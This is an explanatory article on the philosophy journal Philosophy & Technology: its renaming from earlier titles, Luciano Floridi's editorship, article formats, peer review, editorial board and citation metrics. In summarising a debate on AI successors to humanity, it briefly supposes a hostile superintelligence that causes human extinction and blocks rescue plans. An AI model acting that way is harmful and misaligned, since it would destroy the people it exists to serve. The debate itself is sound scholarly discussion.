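# The journal Philosophy &amp; Technology: founding, editorial practice and subject matter under Luciano Floridi

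## How a policy journal became Philosophy &amp; Technology

*Philosophy & Technology* is a peer-reviewed journal on the philosophy of technology. Springer publishes it, and the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has been its editor-in-chief since 2010. The first issue appeared in March 2011 as volume 24 because Springer continued the volume numbering of an older quarterly, *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*, whose last issue was dated December 2010.

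Philosophers of technology ask what tools and machines are, how they change the people who use them, and who should answer for the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces these questions from Plato and Aristotle through Francis Bacon to Martin Heidegger, and places the formation of the contemporary field between the mid-nineteenth and the mid-twentieth century. By 2010 the field already had its own journal. The Society for Philosophy and Technology, which dates from 1976, had started an electronic quarterly in 1995 and renamed it *Techné: Research in Philosophy and Technology* in 2000. Two former presidents of the society, Carl Mitcham and Langdon Winner, sat on the first board of Springer's new journal.

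Floridi came from a neighbouring specialism, the philosophy of information. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he was professor of philosophy at the University of Hertfordshire from 2009 to 2014 and held the UNESCO Chair in Information and Computer Ethics there. In *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, Floridi (2009) defines the philosophy of information as the critical study of what information is, how it changes and how people use it. His definition also covers the use of computational and information-theoretic methods on philosophical problems of any kind, including old ones about knowledge or meaning.

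### Four titles and one volume count

*Philosophy & Technology* began as *Knowledge in Society* (1988), a quarterly from the Transaction Periodicals Consortium at Rutgers University. Its catalogue record also lists the University of Pittsburgh's School of Library and Information Science as a corporate author. The journal became *Knowledge and Policy* in 1991 and *Knowledge, Technology, & Policy* in 1998. Transaction first published it under that title, and Springer later took it over.

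| Title | Volumes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge in Society* | 1–3 | spring 1988 to winter 1990–91 |
| *Knowledge and Policy* | 4–10 | from 1991 |
| *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* | 11–23 | spring/summer 1998 to December 2010 |
| *Philosophy & Technology* | 24 onward | from March 2011 |

The volume numbering never restarted, so the first volume published under the name Philosophy & Technology was volume 24. From 1998 on, the volume number is the year minus 1987.

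This is also why people disagree about the journal's age. Those who date it from 1988 are counting the whole series of titles, and librarians have good grounds for doing so, because the Texas A&M University catalogue record for *Philosophy & Technology* (2011) gives *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* as its previous title. But the same record starts the journal at volume 24, number 1, and the journal has its own ISSN (the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical). Floridi called it new, and his Oxford profile also describes it that way. The 1988 date is useful to a librarian tracing back issues, but 2010 is much better for questions about what the editors wanted or printed, since the name, the editor-in-chief and the stated subject all date from then.

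Little in the recent history of *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* suggested that it would become a philosophy journal. David Clarke edited it in the years before 2007. He then died in France, and Ilpo Koskinen took over. In *From the editor*, Koskinen (2007) wrote that he had not known Clarke personally and that Irving Louis Horowitz had promised to write about Clarke's work and legacy. Koskinen announced no change of direction. He thought the best way to honour Clarke was to keep the journal timely and interesting and to continue publishing new knowledge in the area described by the three nouns in its title.

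### The last volume

Three years later the contents looked very different. Volume 23 opened with a 281-page double issue titled *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of technology*, guest-edited by Hilmi Demir, a philosopher at Bilkent University in Ankara. In *The fourth revolution*, Demir (2010) introduced the papers and explained why he had chosen Floridi's work as the theme. The title phrase comes from Floridi, who holds that information technology is changing how people see themselves, as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each did before.

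Contributors criticized Floridi's views. Among the papers in PhilArchive's *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* listing, Tony Doyle's addresses information ethics, Floridi's theory that everything has some intrinsic value insofar as it is an information object. Doyle argues that Floridi fails to justify widening the moral community that far. Michael Byron agrees with Floridi that a revolution is coming but thinks it will end traditional ethical theory. Patrick Allo discusses a more technical problem, the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. On the standard account, a statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out, so a contradiction, which rules out all of them, carries the most. Floridi avoids this result by requiring information to be true. Allo replies that this requirement does not exclude contradictions by itself, because some logicians accept that a few contradictions are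 true.

Floridi answered the contributors in the same issue. Donald Gillies had agreed that information is real but wanted an Aristotelian rather than a Platonic version of the claim. Floridi called Gillies's analysis of his work "absolutely spot on" but still preferred Plato, and he declined to argue the matter out. Demir also edited the book version of the collection, *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, which Springer published later.

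The only evidence that the double issue was a step toward Floridi's appointment is that both happened in the same year.

The rest of the volume, introduced by Mariarosaria Taddeo, dealt with trust and technology. Joseph Pitt argued that nobody can answer the question "Can we trust technology?", because there is no such thing as technology in general. He thought it sensible to ask whether to trust a given person to do a given thing. S. D. Noam Cook accepted Pitt's conclusion but disputed his account of trust. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes asked whether an artefact can be trustworthy at all. If trust is only a rational bet on how something will behave, trusting a device is in principle the same as judging it reliable. But on other accounts, trust means crediting the trusted party with certain motives, which makes a device a much odder candidate.

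The journal still published work on policy. Raphael Cohen-Almagor wanted internet service providers and web hosts to take responsibility for the content they carried. Michael Nelson objected that holding them responsible would stifle the openness that had encouraged innovation on the internet, and Dorothy Denning preferred to let communities of users report bad material, as YouTube did. Evan Selinger and Kyle Powys Whyte examined "nudges", small changes to the setting in which people make a choice that steer them without forbidding anything. They argued that a nudge is morally acceptable only if, among other things, its designers can show that they are competent to offer it. Luc Bovens and Trevor Pinch each wrote a response.

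So the old journal was already publishing philosophy of technology before it changed its name. Seven authors from the trust papers (Selinger, Pitt, Kroes, Charles Ess, Jeroen van den Hoven, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Pieter Vermaas) were on the first board of *Philosophy & Technology*. The new journal also brought back the arrangement of a main paper followed by short replies as one of its regular formats.

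### From announcement to first issue

Floridi announced *Philosophy & Technology* on his blog in May 2010, with a description of the journal's scope, a board and submission instructions. On 1 July he placed a shorter notice, headed "a new journal by Springer", in The Reasoner (2010), a monthly gazette for people who work on logic and reasoning. The notice advertised up to two prizes a year for unpublished papers, each worth €500, half in cash and half in Springer books. The winning papers would be published in the journal, which was a way to attract manuscripts to a title that had not yet published anything.

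Springer began putting the new journal's papers online before the first issue came out. Albert Borgmann's paper appeared on 29 July 2010, and one by Hans Peter Hahn and Jens Soentgen followed two days later. *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* was still running, and Floridi's replies to Demir's contributors went online in August. For about five months, Springer published articles for the new journal while the old one finished its last volume. Floridi's opening essay went online on 27 January 2011. A circular headed *New Journal* offered it free and announced the "launching issue" for March, when volume 24, issue 1 came out.

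Springer's reason for replacing the old journal is unclear. Floridi did not mention *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* in the May announcement or the July notice, and neither he nor Springer seems to have published a reason for retiring it. The last volume's drift toward philosophy makes the change of name look natural in hindsight, but it does not explain who wanted the change or whether falling submissions, sales or something else prompted it.

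### What the journal set out to publish

According to the scope statement in the May announcement, technologies change the world faster and faster, and also change how people see themselves and their responsibilities. They have brought great benefits, but also urgent new challenges that are quickly becoming more complex and global. The journal was meant to improve the "critical understanding of the conceptual nature and practical consequences of technologies", and so provide foundations for developing them fruitfully and sustainably.

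The scope statement repeats a phrase from Floridi's 2009 essay, in which he wrote of problems whose "complexity and global dimensions are rapidly expanding". He was describing information and communication technologies there, and for the journal he extended the diagnosis to all technology.

The list of subjects is correspondingly wide. It takes in the classic problems of the field, theories of technology and its methods and concepts, as well as practical questions about how people develop technologies and put them to use. The editors promised particular attention to newer areas:

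- nanotechnologies
- medical, genetic and biotechnologies
- neurotechnologies
- information and communication technologies
- AI and robotics
- the philosophy of engineering

After these came a few issues, such as environmental risk, globalization, security and biological enhancement. AI shared an entry with robotics, the fifth of six, and the wording gave it no more weight than nanotechnology. An author in 2010 could not have guessed from the list which areas would grow.

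In the statement, the editors were just as open about who could contribute, inviting good work "regardless of the tradition, school of thought or disciplinary background" behind it. This mattered because analytic philosophers, who prize formal argument, often publish in different journals from those who follow Heidegger or other continental thinkers. The editors also asked for papers that apply the philosophy of technology to computer science, cognitive science, law and the social sciences. They wanted authors to avoid needless technicalities while representing the technology accurately, and to propose solutions as well as describe problems.

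The predecessor had policy in its title and made it part of the subject, whereas the new journal mentioned policy mainly in describing its intended readers. Philosophers would write most of the work, and the editors hoped it would also reach scientists, scholars in the humanities, professional bodies, research and development institutions, and policy-makers in politics and business. The scope statement does not show whether it reached them.

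### The opening letter and the first issue

The first issue opens with an editor letter, Springer's label for a short signed essay by the editor-in-chief. In the three-page letter, *Harmonising physis and techne*, Floridi (2011) argued that philosophy has a role between nature (*physis* in Greek) and technology (*techne*).

Floridi starts from the idea that the history of cultures can be read as a history of growing distance from nature, with a thickening layer of technology between human beings and the natural course of events. A culture forms when a society has pulled far enough away from the physical world to have resources left over for expressing itself with some stability. This requires what Floridi describes as a gap between surviving and living. He adds that the resulting culture need not be good, since the gap may come from oppression as easily as from the division of labour.

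So a culture can exist before writing but hardly before technology. Floridi accepts that remarkable people might, in principle, start a culture with their bare hands, but he thinks this rarely happens. His example is the stylites, Christian ascetics who withdrew from the world to live on top of pillars but still needed the pillars, and peasants to bring them food.

If Floridi is right about this, no one can return to nature without technology and keep a culture, so the remaining task is to reconcile nature and technology. He had made that case at more length in 2009, when he wrote of a "marriage" between *physis* and *techne*. He argued that their reconciliation, like the success of a marriage, depends on what the partners put into it, whereas whether two chemicals will mix is already settled.

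In the 2009 version, Floridi reported that data centres used 0.6% of the world's electricity in 2000 and 1% in 2005, and cited a projection that their emissions would reach 670 million tonnes a year by 2020. He also cited an estimate that digital technologies would by then be saving 7.8 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, five times what they would emit. He took the positive balance as grounds for optimism and concluded that, since some harm is unavoidable, the sensible aim is to limit it and outweigh it with good. On this view, an environmentalist who rejects any technology that emits carbon, whatever it saves elsewhere, is making a mistake. However, his optimism rests on the savings estimate, which was a forecast and therefore weaker evidence than the electricity figures for past years.

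The papers after the letter were varied. Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology at the University of Montana, contributed "The Here and Now: Theory, Technology, and Actuality". Hahn and Soentgen wrote on substances, which they called the hidden side of the material world. Diane Michelfelder's "Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines" was free to read. Selinger and Whyte, who had recently contributed to the old journal's issue on trust, joined Jesús Aguilar in a commentary on action schemes. Of these four titles, only Michelfelder's suggests an interest in artificial intelligence.

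## What the journal publishes and who decides

When the editors announced *Philosophy & Technology* in May 2010, they offered seven formats. Research articles were the main format, and most of the others let philosophers answer each other in print. The table compares the 2010 terms with those on the journal's Springer page in May 2024.

| Format | Terms in 2010 | Terms in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research article | Original results, usually up to 10,000 words | Double-blind review if within scope |
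| Target article | An accepted research article that the board picks and prints with short invited commentaries | No mention |
| Review article | A critical synthesis of recent work or of several related books, usually up to 10,000 words | Proposal to the assistant editor |
| Commentary | Up to 2,000 words on an article already published | By invitation only |
| Book symposium | Up to four commentators and the author's reply, usually 10,000 words in all | Proposal to the assistant editor |
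| Special issue | A guest editor takes charge of a whole issue | Topical collection, with a proposal to the publisher |
| Focused debate | Submitted and invited papers on one theme inside a normal issue | Proposal to the assistant editor |

The biggest change is that every commentary now needs an invitation. In 2010, a reader who disagreed with a published article could send in a reply without one. Target articles were a separate format, for which the board chose the article and invited the commentators. A referee could even rework a report on the manuscript into one of the printed commentaries. Little now separates the two formats, which may be why the journal's page no longer mentions target articles. In June 2025, Springer's Philosophy & Technology page still told anyone who wanted to write a "reply article" to contact the assistant editor.

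Commentaries are nevertheless common. The Philosophy Paperboy, a website that tracks new philosophy papers, lists 46 of the journal's papers as newer than an early 2024 article on human extinction. Sixteen of them are labelled in their titles as a comment, commentary, reply or response. Some exchanges run to three papers. One article defended a right not to be subjected to AI profiling based on publicly available data. It was followed by "A Comment on Ploug" and then "A Reply to Holm".

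The special issue changed more gradually. An index of *Philosophy & Technology* issues names guest editors for 18 of the 33 issues it lists between 2011 and 2019, including all four in 2018 and none in 2016. The guest-edited issues covered themes including computer games, human enhancement and cyber deterrence. But guest editors did not always get the whole issue. The second issue of 2018, on "Countercultures of data", also contained the end of a book symposium on an unrelated subject. Topical collections make this looser practice official, since Springer groups the papers by theme and they need not share an issue. It is unclear what role this leaves for the focused debate, the 2010 name for a themed group of papers inside a normal issue.

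That symposium is a fair example of its format. In *Technology and the virtues*, Vallor (2018) replied to comments on her book of the same name by Don Howard, Emily McRae and Howard Curzer. The three had first presented their comments at an American Philosophical Association meeting in Kansas City in March 2017. Diane Michelfelder, a member of the journal's board since 2010, had proposed and moderated the session, and then organized the publication. In 2010, the editors had encouraged submissions of papers from conferences and workshops.

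### From submission to decision

Authors submit research articles through an online system, and the editors first check whether each article falls within the journal's scope. If it does, they send it out for double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Springer says peer review takes three months on average. The published procedure does not specify who makes the final decision, but it bars executive editors and board members from handling their own submissions, which suggests that they handle other people's.

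The reviewers' work is sometimes visible in the finished paper. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) thank an anonymous reviewer for distinguishing a disaster that kills all humans from one that kills every sentient being. The first would leave some value in the world, because other animals would survive. In another footnote, they answer a reviewer who had asked whether artificial beings would find their own existence desirable, or whether only their makers would. They submitted the paper on 24 July 2023, and the editors accepted it on 12 January 2024.

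A commentary gets a much shorter review, by the editor-in-chief, sometimes with the executive editors. *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (Battisti, 2025) replies to a paper by Lavazza. The editors accepted it on 2 May 2025, the day they received it. Springer states on its page that all submissions go through double-blind review, but this can hardly be true of commentaries, since the editors have invited the author and one of them does the reviewing.

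According to Philosophy & Technology's *Topical Collection Submission Information*, prospective guest editors should read Springer's explanation of the process, fill in a form and send their proposal to Springer. In 2010 they would have written to the journal's assistant editor. The notice promises a fast decision but doesn't specify whether Springer or Floridi makes it. Who decides matters because a topical collection commits the journal to a theme and gives an outsider a large part in choosing the authors.

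### An exchange about human extinction

Lavazza works at the University of Pavia and Vilaça at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. They start from the claim that human beings collectively have intrinsic value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake. They support it with the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its surroundings. On this view, if nothing beyond the Earth has value, life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale, and humans, as its most valuable part, matter most.

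Lavazza and Vilaça propose building humanoid robots as successors if nobody can prevent human extinction any longer, because the climate has passed a point of no return or an incurable virus is spreading. Engineers would not upload a person's mind but would give a robot that person's memories as stories, images and sounds, along with character traits drawn from the person's history. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to be her sick daughter. The plan requires a slow disaster, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to carry it out.

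The robots would probably not be conscious, and many philosophers think that only sentient beings have intrinsic value. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a world of such robots would preserve only part of the value humans have. But they think the robots could behave well, and might restart life from chemical components or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings exist again. On this view the robots would be worth more than mere tools, because they could bring back beings with intrinsic value.

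Someone would also have to decide which people and which traits to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that governments or voters could ever agree on this, so they would leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, which people could first vote to trust. They add that the same method might help with hard collective decisions today.

This looks like the weakest step in the argument. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that training data and designers can be biased, and they want the best experts to build the system under worldwide scrutiny. But the experts would still have to choose its goal. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest prosocial attitudes and non-violence, but concede that a good society sometimes needs assertiveness and toughness. People who disagree about which traits to preserve will disagree about the training goal for the same reasons, so the algorithm would move the dispute to an earlier stage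 without settling it.

The philosopher Walter Glannon raised a related point in the first commentary. According to Lavazza and Vilaça's *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), he asked whether creating such beings could produce any value, and whether being incapable of moral failure would really make them better than fallible humans. He also doubted that machine learning could produce perfect successors, because they would rest on human concepts if they resembled humans, and human standards would not apply to them if they were completely different.

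Lavazza and Vilaça agreed that machine learning guarantees nothing. They said the robot successors would not be infallible, because they would need some freedom to cope with an unpredictable environment. The robots would start without some of the selfish and aggressive tendencies that humans inherit, but nobody could promise that they would build an ideal society. Lavazza and Vilaça wrote that the algorithm's purpose was to speed up moral progress, a more modest claim than in the article, where they had presented it as a kind of super-expert.

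The second commentator was Alexandre Erler, of National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worried that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might do more good if people spent them on preventing it, including through work on AI safety. A hostile superintelligence could itself cause the extinction and then block the plan for successors. Lavazza and Vilaça had anticipated this, and suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop such an AI. Erler replied that a network that powerful could presumably protect living humans too, so the safety problem would already be solved and nobody would need successors to deal with this threat.

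Erler granted that it would be irresponsible to plan only for success, and that some precaution against the worst case makes sense. The question is then how much such a precaution would protect people. On one well-known theory, a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires continues. If a machine can have such states without experience, people could in principle live on as unconscious robots. And if some good things in life, such as knowledge or achievement, do not depend on experience, this survival could even be good for them.

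Erler was not persuaded. He asked how many people would want extra years of life if they had to spend them in a state like sleepwalking, even if they wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He concluded that the case for successors is much stronger if they are conscious, and that Lavazza and Vilaça's argument is therefore better read as a reason to study how to build conscious AI, how to test for it and what the ethical dangers are.

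Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, replied that people can work on preventing extinction and prepare successors at the same time. This is true, but Erler's worry was about limited resources, and the two projects can still compete for the same money. They argued more convincingly that an AI built to rescue humanity could also go wrong, so the safety risk is not unique to their scheme. They also suggested that successors might be part biological, using brain organoids (small lab-grown models of brain tissue) connected to digital devices. That is at least a step toward meeting Erler's demand for consciousness, though they did not address the sleepwalking example.

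Lavazza and Vilaça also misread Erler in their reply. He had complained that they were using advanced AI "to help develop a mitigation strategy" when they could have concentrated on avoiding the disaster. They quoted those words as if he were recommending the strategy, and said they agreed with him. An outside referee might have caught the mistake.

The exchange took twelve weeks, from the article's publication on 1 February 2024 to the second reply on 25 April. The editors received Erler's commentary on 3 March and accepted it the next day. The commentary is five pages long and the article 21. Five pages were enough for Erler to develop two objections properly, and for Lavazza and Vilaça to make concessions to Glannon in print. Three pages were less adequate for their reply to Erler, which introduces organoids in a single paragraph and cites another work instead of discussing the ethical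 problems.

### The editors

In 2010 Floridi had seven executive editors, the associate editors who work most closely with him. They were Adam Briggle, Steve Clarke, Inmaculada de Melo-Martin, Søren Riis, Federica Russo, Evan Selinger and Pieter Vermaas. The announcement listed no fields for them. Springer's April 2024 list, Philosophy & Technology's *Editors*, has eleven different people, each with a field.

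| Executive editor | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Blanchard | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Ethics, policy and technology |
| Vincent Blok | Wageningen | Philosophy of technology |
| Andrew Iliadis | Temple | Continental philosophy and media studies |
| Glen Miller | Texas A&M | Environmental philosophy and technology |
| Patricia Mindus | Uppsala | Politics and technology |
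| Thomas Powers | Delaware | Philosophy of engineering and technology |
| Giuseppe Primiero | Milan | Philosophy of computer science and technology |
| Alberto Romele | Sorbonne Nouvelle and Turin | Philosophy of technology |
| Judith Simon | Hamburg | Epistemology and technology |
| John Symons | Kansas | Computation, cognition and philosophy |
| David Watson | University College London | AI, data science and machine learning |

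Three of the eleven fields are about computing, and none is about medicine, biotechnology, neurotechnology or nanotechnology, although those subjects came first in the 2010 list of new areas. A paper on gene editing would therefore have no obvious editor.

All seven original executive editors had moved to the wider editorial board by 2024. Of that board's 28 members in 2010, all but Peter Kroes remained. With the former executive editors and eleven newcomers, it had grown to 45. Several of the newcomers, including David Gunkel, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Elizabeth Buchanan, had guest-edited issues before joining. Primiero, who co-edited an issue on the history and philosophy of computing in 2014, later became an executive editor.

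Board members are almost never replaced, so the board probably does little of the regular work. Springer also does not seem to maintain the list carefully. It places Ruth Chadwick at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, the same affiliation it gives for Buchanan directly above her. Chadwick was at Cardiff in the 2010 list, so this looks like a copying error. The executive editors are a better guide to who runs the journal, though they may have changed since April 2024.

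Floridi has continued to run the journal while changing universities. The 2010 announcement listed him at both Hertfordshire and Oxford. He later became Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information at the Oxford Internet Institute, and the 2024 list still gave Oxford as his address. According to the *Press* page of his website in May 2026, he is the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center and a professor in the university's Cognitive Science Program. He is also professor of sociology of culture and communication at Bologna, and he remains the journal's editor-in-chief.

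### When editors are also authors

Philosophy of technology is a fairly small field, so the people qualified to edit a journal in it often write for it too. Borgmann, Michelfelder and Selinger were all on the board when their work appeared in the first issue. Watson, now the executive editor for AI, also wrote "On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning", an article in the journal that drew a commentary and a reply.

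Under the rules Philosophy & Technology had in force in 2024, executive editors and board members may submit research articles, which go through the same double-blind review as other submissions, and the author takes no part in handling them. The editor-in-chief may not publish original research articles in the journal. The stricter rule makes sense for Floridi, because any colleague who handled his paper would be judging the person in charge. It is less clear how much the other rule achieves, since whoever handles the paper may still know that a fellow editor wrote it.

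Floridi nevertheless writes for the journal often. sdvig press' online bibliography *Luciano Floridi* lists "Energy, risks, and metatechnology" and "The new ethical responsibilities of internet service providers", both from the journal's first year. The bibliography does not record article types, so it cannot show whether he has followed the rule from the start. The rule does not apply to editor letters because Springer does not class them as research. The published review procedures do not apply to them either, as they cover only original research and commentaries.

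Readers can cite an editor letter just as they would a research article, although no outside referee has had to approve it. No critic seems to have written about this gap. Lavazza and Vilaça's reply to Erler cites Floridi's 2023 letter on ChatGPT and one of his books, and under the rules for commentaries Floridi would have reviewed that reply himself. The citations are no sign of pressure, since Floridi is one of the best-known writers on AI ethics and Lavazza and Vilaça had cited the same book in their refereed article. The label "Editor Letter" also marks the piece as a signed opinion, but an ordinary citation gives the author, title, volume and year and leaves out the article type.

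## Readership, submissions and citations

Scopus, Elsevier's database of scholarly publications, records each item's document type, which affects the journal's CiteScore. CiteScore is the average number of citations per paper over four years. Between 2021 and 2024, *Philosophy & Technology* published 309 papers that counted toward the score, and they received 3,510 citations in those same years, so the CiteScore for 2024 is 11.4.

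CiteScore counts only articles, reviews, conference papers, book chapters and data papers, according to Elsevier's support page *What is CiteScore?* (2025). An editor letter should therefore not affect the score if Scopus classifies it as an editorial or a letter. If Scopus classifies it as an article, the letter and its citations both count. It is unclear how Scopus classifies Floridi's letters.

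The scores up to 2023 come from MOST Wiedzy, a Polish research portal.

| Year | CiteScore | Year | CiteScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0 | 2018 | 2.9 |
| 2012 | 0.3 | 2019 | 4.4 |
| 2013 | 0.7 | 2020 | 6.3 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 2021 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 2022 | 6.8 |
| 2016 | 1.6 | 2023 | 10.4 |
| 2017 | 2.0 | 2024 | 11.4 |

Elsevier originally used a three-year window and counted every type of document, including letters. It has since recalculated the scores back to 2011 by the current method, according to its guide *Metrics* (2023), so the years are comparable.

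The first few scores were bound to be low. A new journal has only new papers, which have had little time to attract citations, and the four-year window did not fill up until 2014. From then on the score grew about tenfold in ten years. (The zero for 2011 also suggests that Scopus gave the journal no credit for citations to *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*.)

The table stops at 2024, but Scopus has since released scores for 2025, which cover 2022 to 2025, as the literary journal Text Matters explains in *Scopus*. The score of a close rival, *AI and Society*, rose from 9.8 to 10.9, according to TU Dresden's *AI & society*. *Philosophy & Technology* would therefore have fallen behind it if its own score had dropped by more than about half a point.

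### First among 854 philosophy titles

In 2024, *Philosophy & Technology* had the highest CiteScore of the 854 titles in Scopus's philosophy category. CiteScore measures the average number of citations per paper. *Synthese*, a much larger philosophy journal, received more than three times as many citations (11,287), but it had published 2,760 papers, so its CiteScore was only 4.1.

The category also mixes several subjects. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* came second (11.2) and *AI and Society* third. Researchers on robots and AI tend to write for fields where papers come out quickly and have long reference lists. The journals that many philosophers would name as the best in the discipline ranked much lower: *Noûs* was 22nd, *Ethics* 38th, *Philosophical Review* 44th and *Mind* 57th. The ranking doesn't show that *Philosophy & Technology* publishes better philosophy than they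 do, and Elsevier itself warns against using CiteScore to compare subjects.

How quickly papers are cited makes a big difference to a four-year measure, because it excludes citations they receive after that period. According to РЦНИ's *Philosophy & Technology* (2023), a fact sheet prepared for Russia's national subscription to Springer Nature, 46% of what the journal had published since the start of 2022 had been cited at least once by 20 April 2023. The figure was 14% for *Philosophical Studies* and 10% for *Topoi*, two other Springer philosophy journals.

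SNIP is meant to correct for such differences by weighing a journal's citations against how much and how quickly authors in its field usually cite, according to SpringerOpen, Springer's open-access imprint. SJR gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals.

| Journal (2024) | CiteScore | SNIP | SJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy & Technology* | 11.4 | 3.14 | 1.86 |
| *International Journal of Social Robotics* | 11.2 | 1.94 | 1.16 |
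| *AI and Society* | 9.8 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| *Journal of Political Philosophy* | 7.6 | 4.47 | 1.50 |
| *Noûs* | 5.6 | 3.51 | 2.80 |
| *Ethics* | 4.1 | 4.78 | 1.73 |
| *Philosophical Review* | 3.9 | 3.84 | 1.77 |

Among the hundred titles with the highest CiteScores in this group, *Philosophy & Technology* ranked sixth on both SNIP and SJR. Only *Noûs* ranked higher on both measures. Adjusting for citing habits moves the journal out of first place, but it remains well ahead of the robotics and AI titles that were next to it on CiteScore.

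In 2020 the journal's SNIP was 2.77, eighth of 576 philosophy titles, according to the Slovenian library system's page *Faktor vpliva za serijsko publikacijo Philosophy and Technology za leto 2020* (2023). By 2024 its SNIP had risen by 13% and its CiteScore by about 80%. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different formulas. But it suggests that most of the increase in CiteScore came from a general rise in citations in the surrounding literature, perhaps because of interest in AI, and that the journal's lead over that literature grew only a little.

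### How far a few papers carry the total

*Philosophy & Technology* narrowly ranked first in 2024. With 50 fewer citations, it would have tied with the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, and one popular paper can easily receive that many. If Scopus counts editor letters as articles, a single letter by Floridi could have made the difference. The journal's place in the top ten was much safer, since it would have had to lose more than 1,500 citations, over 40% of its total, to drop out.

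The all-time figures show more clearly how concentrated the citations are. Exaly's *Most Cited Articles of Philosophy and Technology*, an undated list, covers 519 papers with about 5,400 citations, an average of 10.4 each. Only one of its 25 most cited papers is from 2020 or later, so the counts probably date from before the 2023 jump in CiteScore. The top paper, on fair and accountable decision-making by algorithms, had 179 citations. The top 25 papers, 5% of the total, had 1,894 citations, or 35%. Without them, the average falls to 7.1.

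Exaly counts 760 citations to Floridi's papers in the journal, 14% of its total. Nuria Oliver, Alex Pentland and Bruno Lepri are next with 169 each, all apparently for the same co-written paper, followed by Shannon Vallor with 158. Six of the 25 most cited papers are Floridi's, led by "Big Data and Their Epistemological Challenge" (2012) with 103 citations.

If Floridi's papers had none of their 760 citations but still counted as papers, the journal's average would fall from 10.4 to 8.9 citations per paper. Removing the papers as well would leave a higher average than 8.9. Floridi's writing therefore helps the journal noticeably but cannot account for most of its citations. This calculation covers only citations to his own papers. An editor's reputation may also attract good authors and readers, but citation counts cannot isolate that effect.

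The most cited papers also help to explain the uneven growth in CiteScore. Ten of the 25 appeared in 2017 and 2018. Both years were inside the window for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 scores, when CiteScore rose from 2.9 to 6.3. The score barely moved over the next two years, as first 2017 and then 2018 dropped out of the window. By 2023 none of those ten papers counted, so the jump to 10.4 that year must have a different explanation.

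### Why there is no Impact Factor

Clarivate, Elsevier's main competitor in citation data, publishes the Journal Impact Factor. The usual version is the number of citations in one year to papers the journal published in the previous two, divided by the number of those papers. Clarivate calculates it only for journals in the Web of Science Core Collection, which consists of four indexes.

Until 2023, a philosophy journal could be in the Web of Science Core Collection and still have no Impact Factor. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The End of Journal Impact Factor Purgatory* (2022) explained that only journals in the science and social science indexes qualified, not those in the Arts and Humanities Citation Index. Clarivate then extended the measure to all four of the collection's indexes, as described in *Announcing changes to the 2023 Journal Citation Reports*.

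*Philosophy & Technology* apparently has no Impact Factor because it is in none of the four Web of Science indexes. MOST Wiedzy gives its Impact Factor as "n/a". In 2026 Springer listed 23 services that index or archive the journal, including Scopus, PhilPapers and the Philosopher's Index, but not Web of Science. It is unclear whether Springer has never applied for inclusion or Clarivate has turned the journal down.

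This is a serious drawback for some authors. If a university or funder requires an Impact Factor, or counts only papers in Web of Science, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology* will not qualify, however high the journal's CiteScore. Authors whose institutions use Scopus rankings can hardly do better in philosophy. Poland's ministry has given the journal 70 out of a possible 200 points every year since 2019, although the journal's CiteScore more than doubled in that time.

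Several websites publish figures for the journal that can be mistaken for a Journal Impact Factor. Exaly gives an "impact factor" of 3.6, calculated from its own citation data. COBISS, the Slovenian system, labels the 2020 SNIP with the Slovenian term for impact factor. Researcher.Life correctly labels its figure as a CiteScore but gives 6.4, the value for 2021. None of these is a Journal Impact Factor, so none is suitable for a promotion form that requires one.

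### Downloads and the first decision

Springer's own page for the journal shows no citation measure at all, only downloads and the time to a first decision.

| Year | Downloads | Median days to first decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 909,960 | 14 |
| 2024 | 1.1 million | 9 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 11 |

Downloads grew by about 65% in two years. SpringerOpen defines a download as a click on the web version, preview, PDF or e-book file of an article, on the journal's site or Springer's platform. Someone who opens an article on screen and then saves the PDF may therefore be counted twice. The figure excludes copies read in outside archives such as PubMed Central, and SpringerOpen does not state whether it removes automated visits. The archive also gets bigger every year, so downloads would probably grow somewhat even if each paper's readership stayed the same.

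Free access probably helps. The journal is a hybrid, with some articles free and others requiring a subscription. According to РЦНИ, 31% of its papers from 2020 to 2023 were available only to subscribers, compared with 44% for *Philosophical Studies* and 43% for *Topoi*.

Downloads are the closest thing to a public measure of readership, but they do not show who the readers are. In 2010 the editors hoped to reach policy-makers and professional bodies as well as philosophers, and 1.5 million downloads would not show whether they had succeeded.

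Half of all authors receive a first decision within 11 days, while Springer states that peer review takes three months on average. These figures are compatible because SpringerOpen defines the first decision as the decision on whether to send a paper out for formal review, which comes before the reviewers have started. A paper can therefore receive a quick first decision and still take months to be accepted, as with Lavazza and Vilaça's article on human extinction, which was accepted 172 days after submission.

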